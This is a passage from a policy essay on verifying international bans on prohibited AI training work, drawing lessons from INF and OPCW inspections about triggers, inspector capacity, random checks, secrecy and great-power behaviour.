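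If the next job used the same mix of tasks and the company released the result to customers, the inspectors should become less suspicious. If this happens after 80% of real repairs and 20% of banned projects, the probability of a banned project drops from 15% to about 4%, and the inspectors close the case. If a government had already mentioned the suspicion publicly, the secretariat would announce that the inspection had not supported it.

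The next job might instead have dropped the customers' tasks and trained only on the ones about machine learning. If 60% of banned projects and 2% of repairs do that, the probability of a banned project rises from 15% to about 84%. This would easily meet Tucker's lower standard and justify wider access, such as interviews with the managers, but not yet punishment.

### Inspections that no government requests

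Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed a system of automatic inspections. The triggers would draw on data about electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with information that companies volunteer. They wanted a neutral secretariat to run the system because its findings would be harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

The INF neutron test worked in much the same way and suggests that an automatic rule can make an inspection somewhat less insulting. But that rule compared a few canisters with two known missiles, while computing triggers would cover a huge amount of varied work with no agreed pattern for a banned job. Even the very good screen described earlier would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million jobs. If each alarm led to a week-long visit by five inspectors, the visits would take 5,000 inspector-weeks a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's inspectorate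 at about 100 people, who could supply perhaps 4,600 inspector-weeks a year.

Most alarms should therefore lead to a routine written question rather than a visit. An alarm that is right less than 1% of the time is enough to justify such a question, but it falls far short of Tucker's standard even for requesting an inspection. If the answer is poor, inspectors could ask for records, then visit if the records don't settle the matter.

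Inspectors should also check some jobs at random, as the INF inspectors did when they had a canister opened even though every reading had matched. Random checks would make a visit less stigmatizing. They would also supply control logs and help estimate how common violations are, which can't be estimated from flagged jobs alone.

Governments would still argue over where to set automatic triggers, and a developer that learned the settings could stay just below them. The settings would also need frequent revision because AI changes quickly. Independent experts would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that borrowed engineers from those companies would bring back the conflict of interest that Tucker wanted to avoid.

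### Delay, secrecy and powerful states

All these steps take time, which a violator could use to finish the prohibited work. The best answer to this serious objection is to ask for access early. Inspectors could demand within hours that a company preserve its logs and hold back a disputed model, then take longer to decide what the work was for. The deadlines for chemical inspections show that the formal steps need not take months, although the second Douma team needed two years to assign responsibility. A temporary hold would still cost an innocent company money, and it would fail if someone had already copied the model.

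Disclosure is a harder problem. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that nuclear treaties have mostly limited missiles and other delivery systems, partly because checking the warheads could expose military secrets. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues expect the same reluctance over AI, and think governments are more likely to accept reporting rules and triggers than deep access to models and training data.

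The INF neutron test avoided this problem by measuring radiation outside a closed canister. Inspectors of AI research could likewise search a company's records to answer narrow questions, such as whether a certain test also ran in other jobs, and take away only the answers. The IAEA's Additional Protocol lets states shield sensitive information during a visit if inspectors can still do their work. To provide ordinary cases for comparison, members of an agreement could deposit routine logs with the secretariat before any dispute, with names and trade secrets removed. But removing details might also remove the clues that distinguish product testing from research. If a military laboratory refused to show its records, inspectors should report the question as unresolved.

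Powerful states may ignore the procedure. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites one week after the Douma attack, more than ten months before the OPCW reported its finding. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Roberts adds that other governments may dispute good evidence because arguing about it is easier than acting on it.

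A procedure can't force a great power to wait, but it can help other governments decide whether to believe an accusation, and they may be less willing to join in sanctions if the accuser has skipped every step. Great powers have also accepted strict rules when the rules bound a rival equally. Wan and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear arms scored highest, at 59, and the INF Treaty scored 54. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has many members and no routine inspections, scored 19. The scores depend on how the researchers weighted each feature, but the pattern suggests that the United States and China might accept stricter verification from each other than from a large international body.

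An international body also depends on its members for money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. OPCW inspectors had only recently returned to Syria, where they confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The OPCW's new head warned that the destruction work might have to stop.
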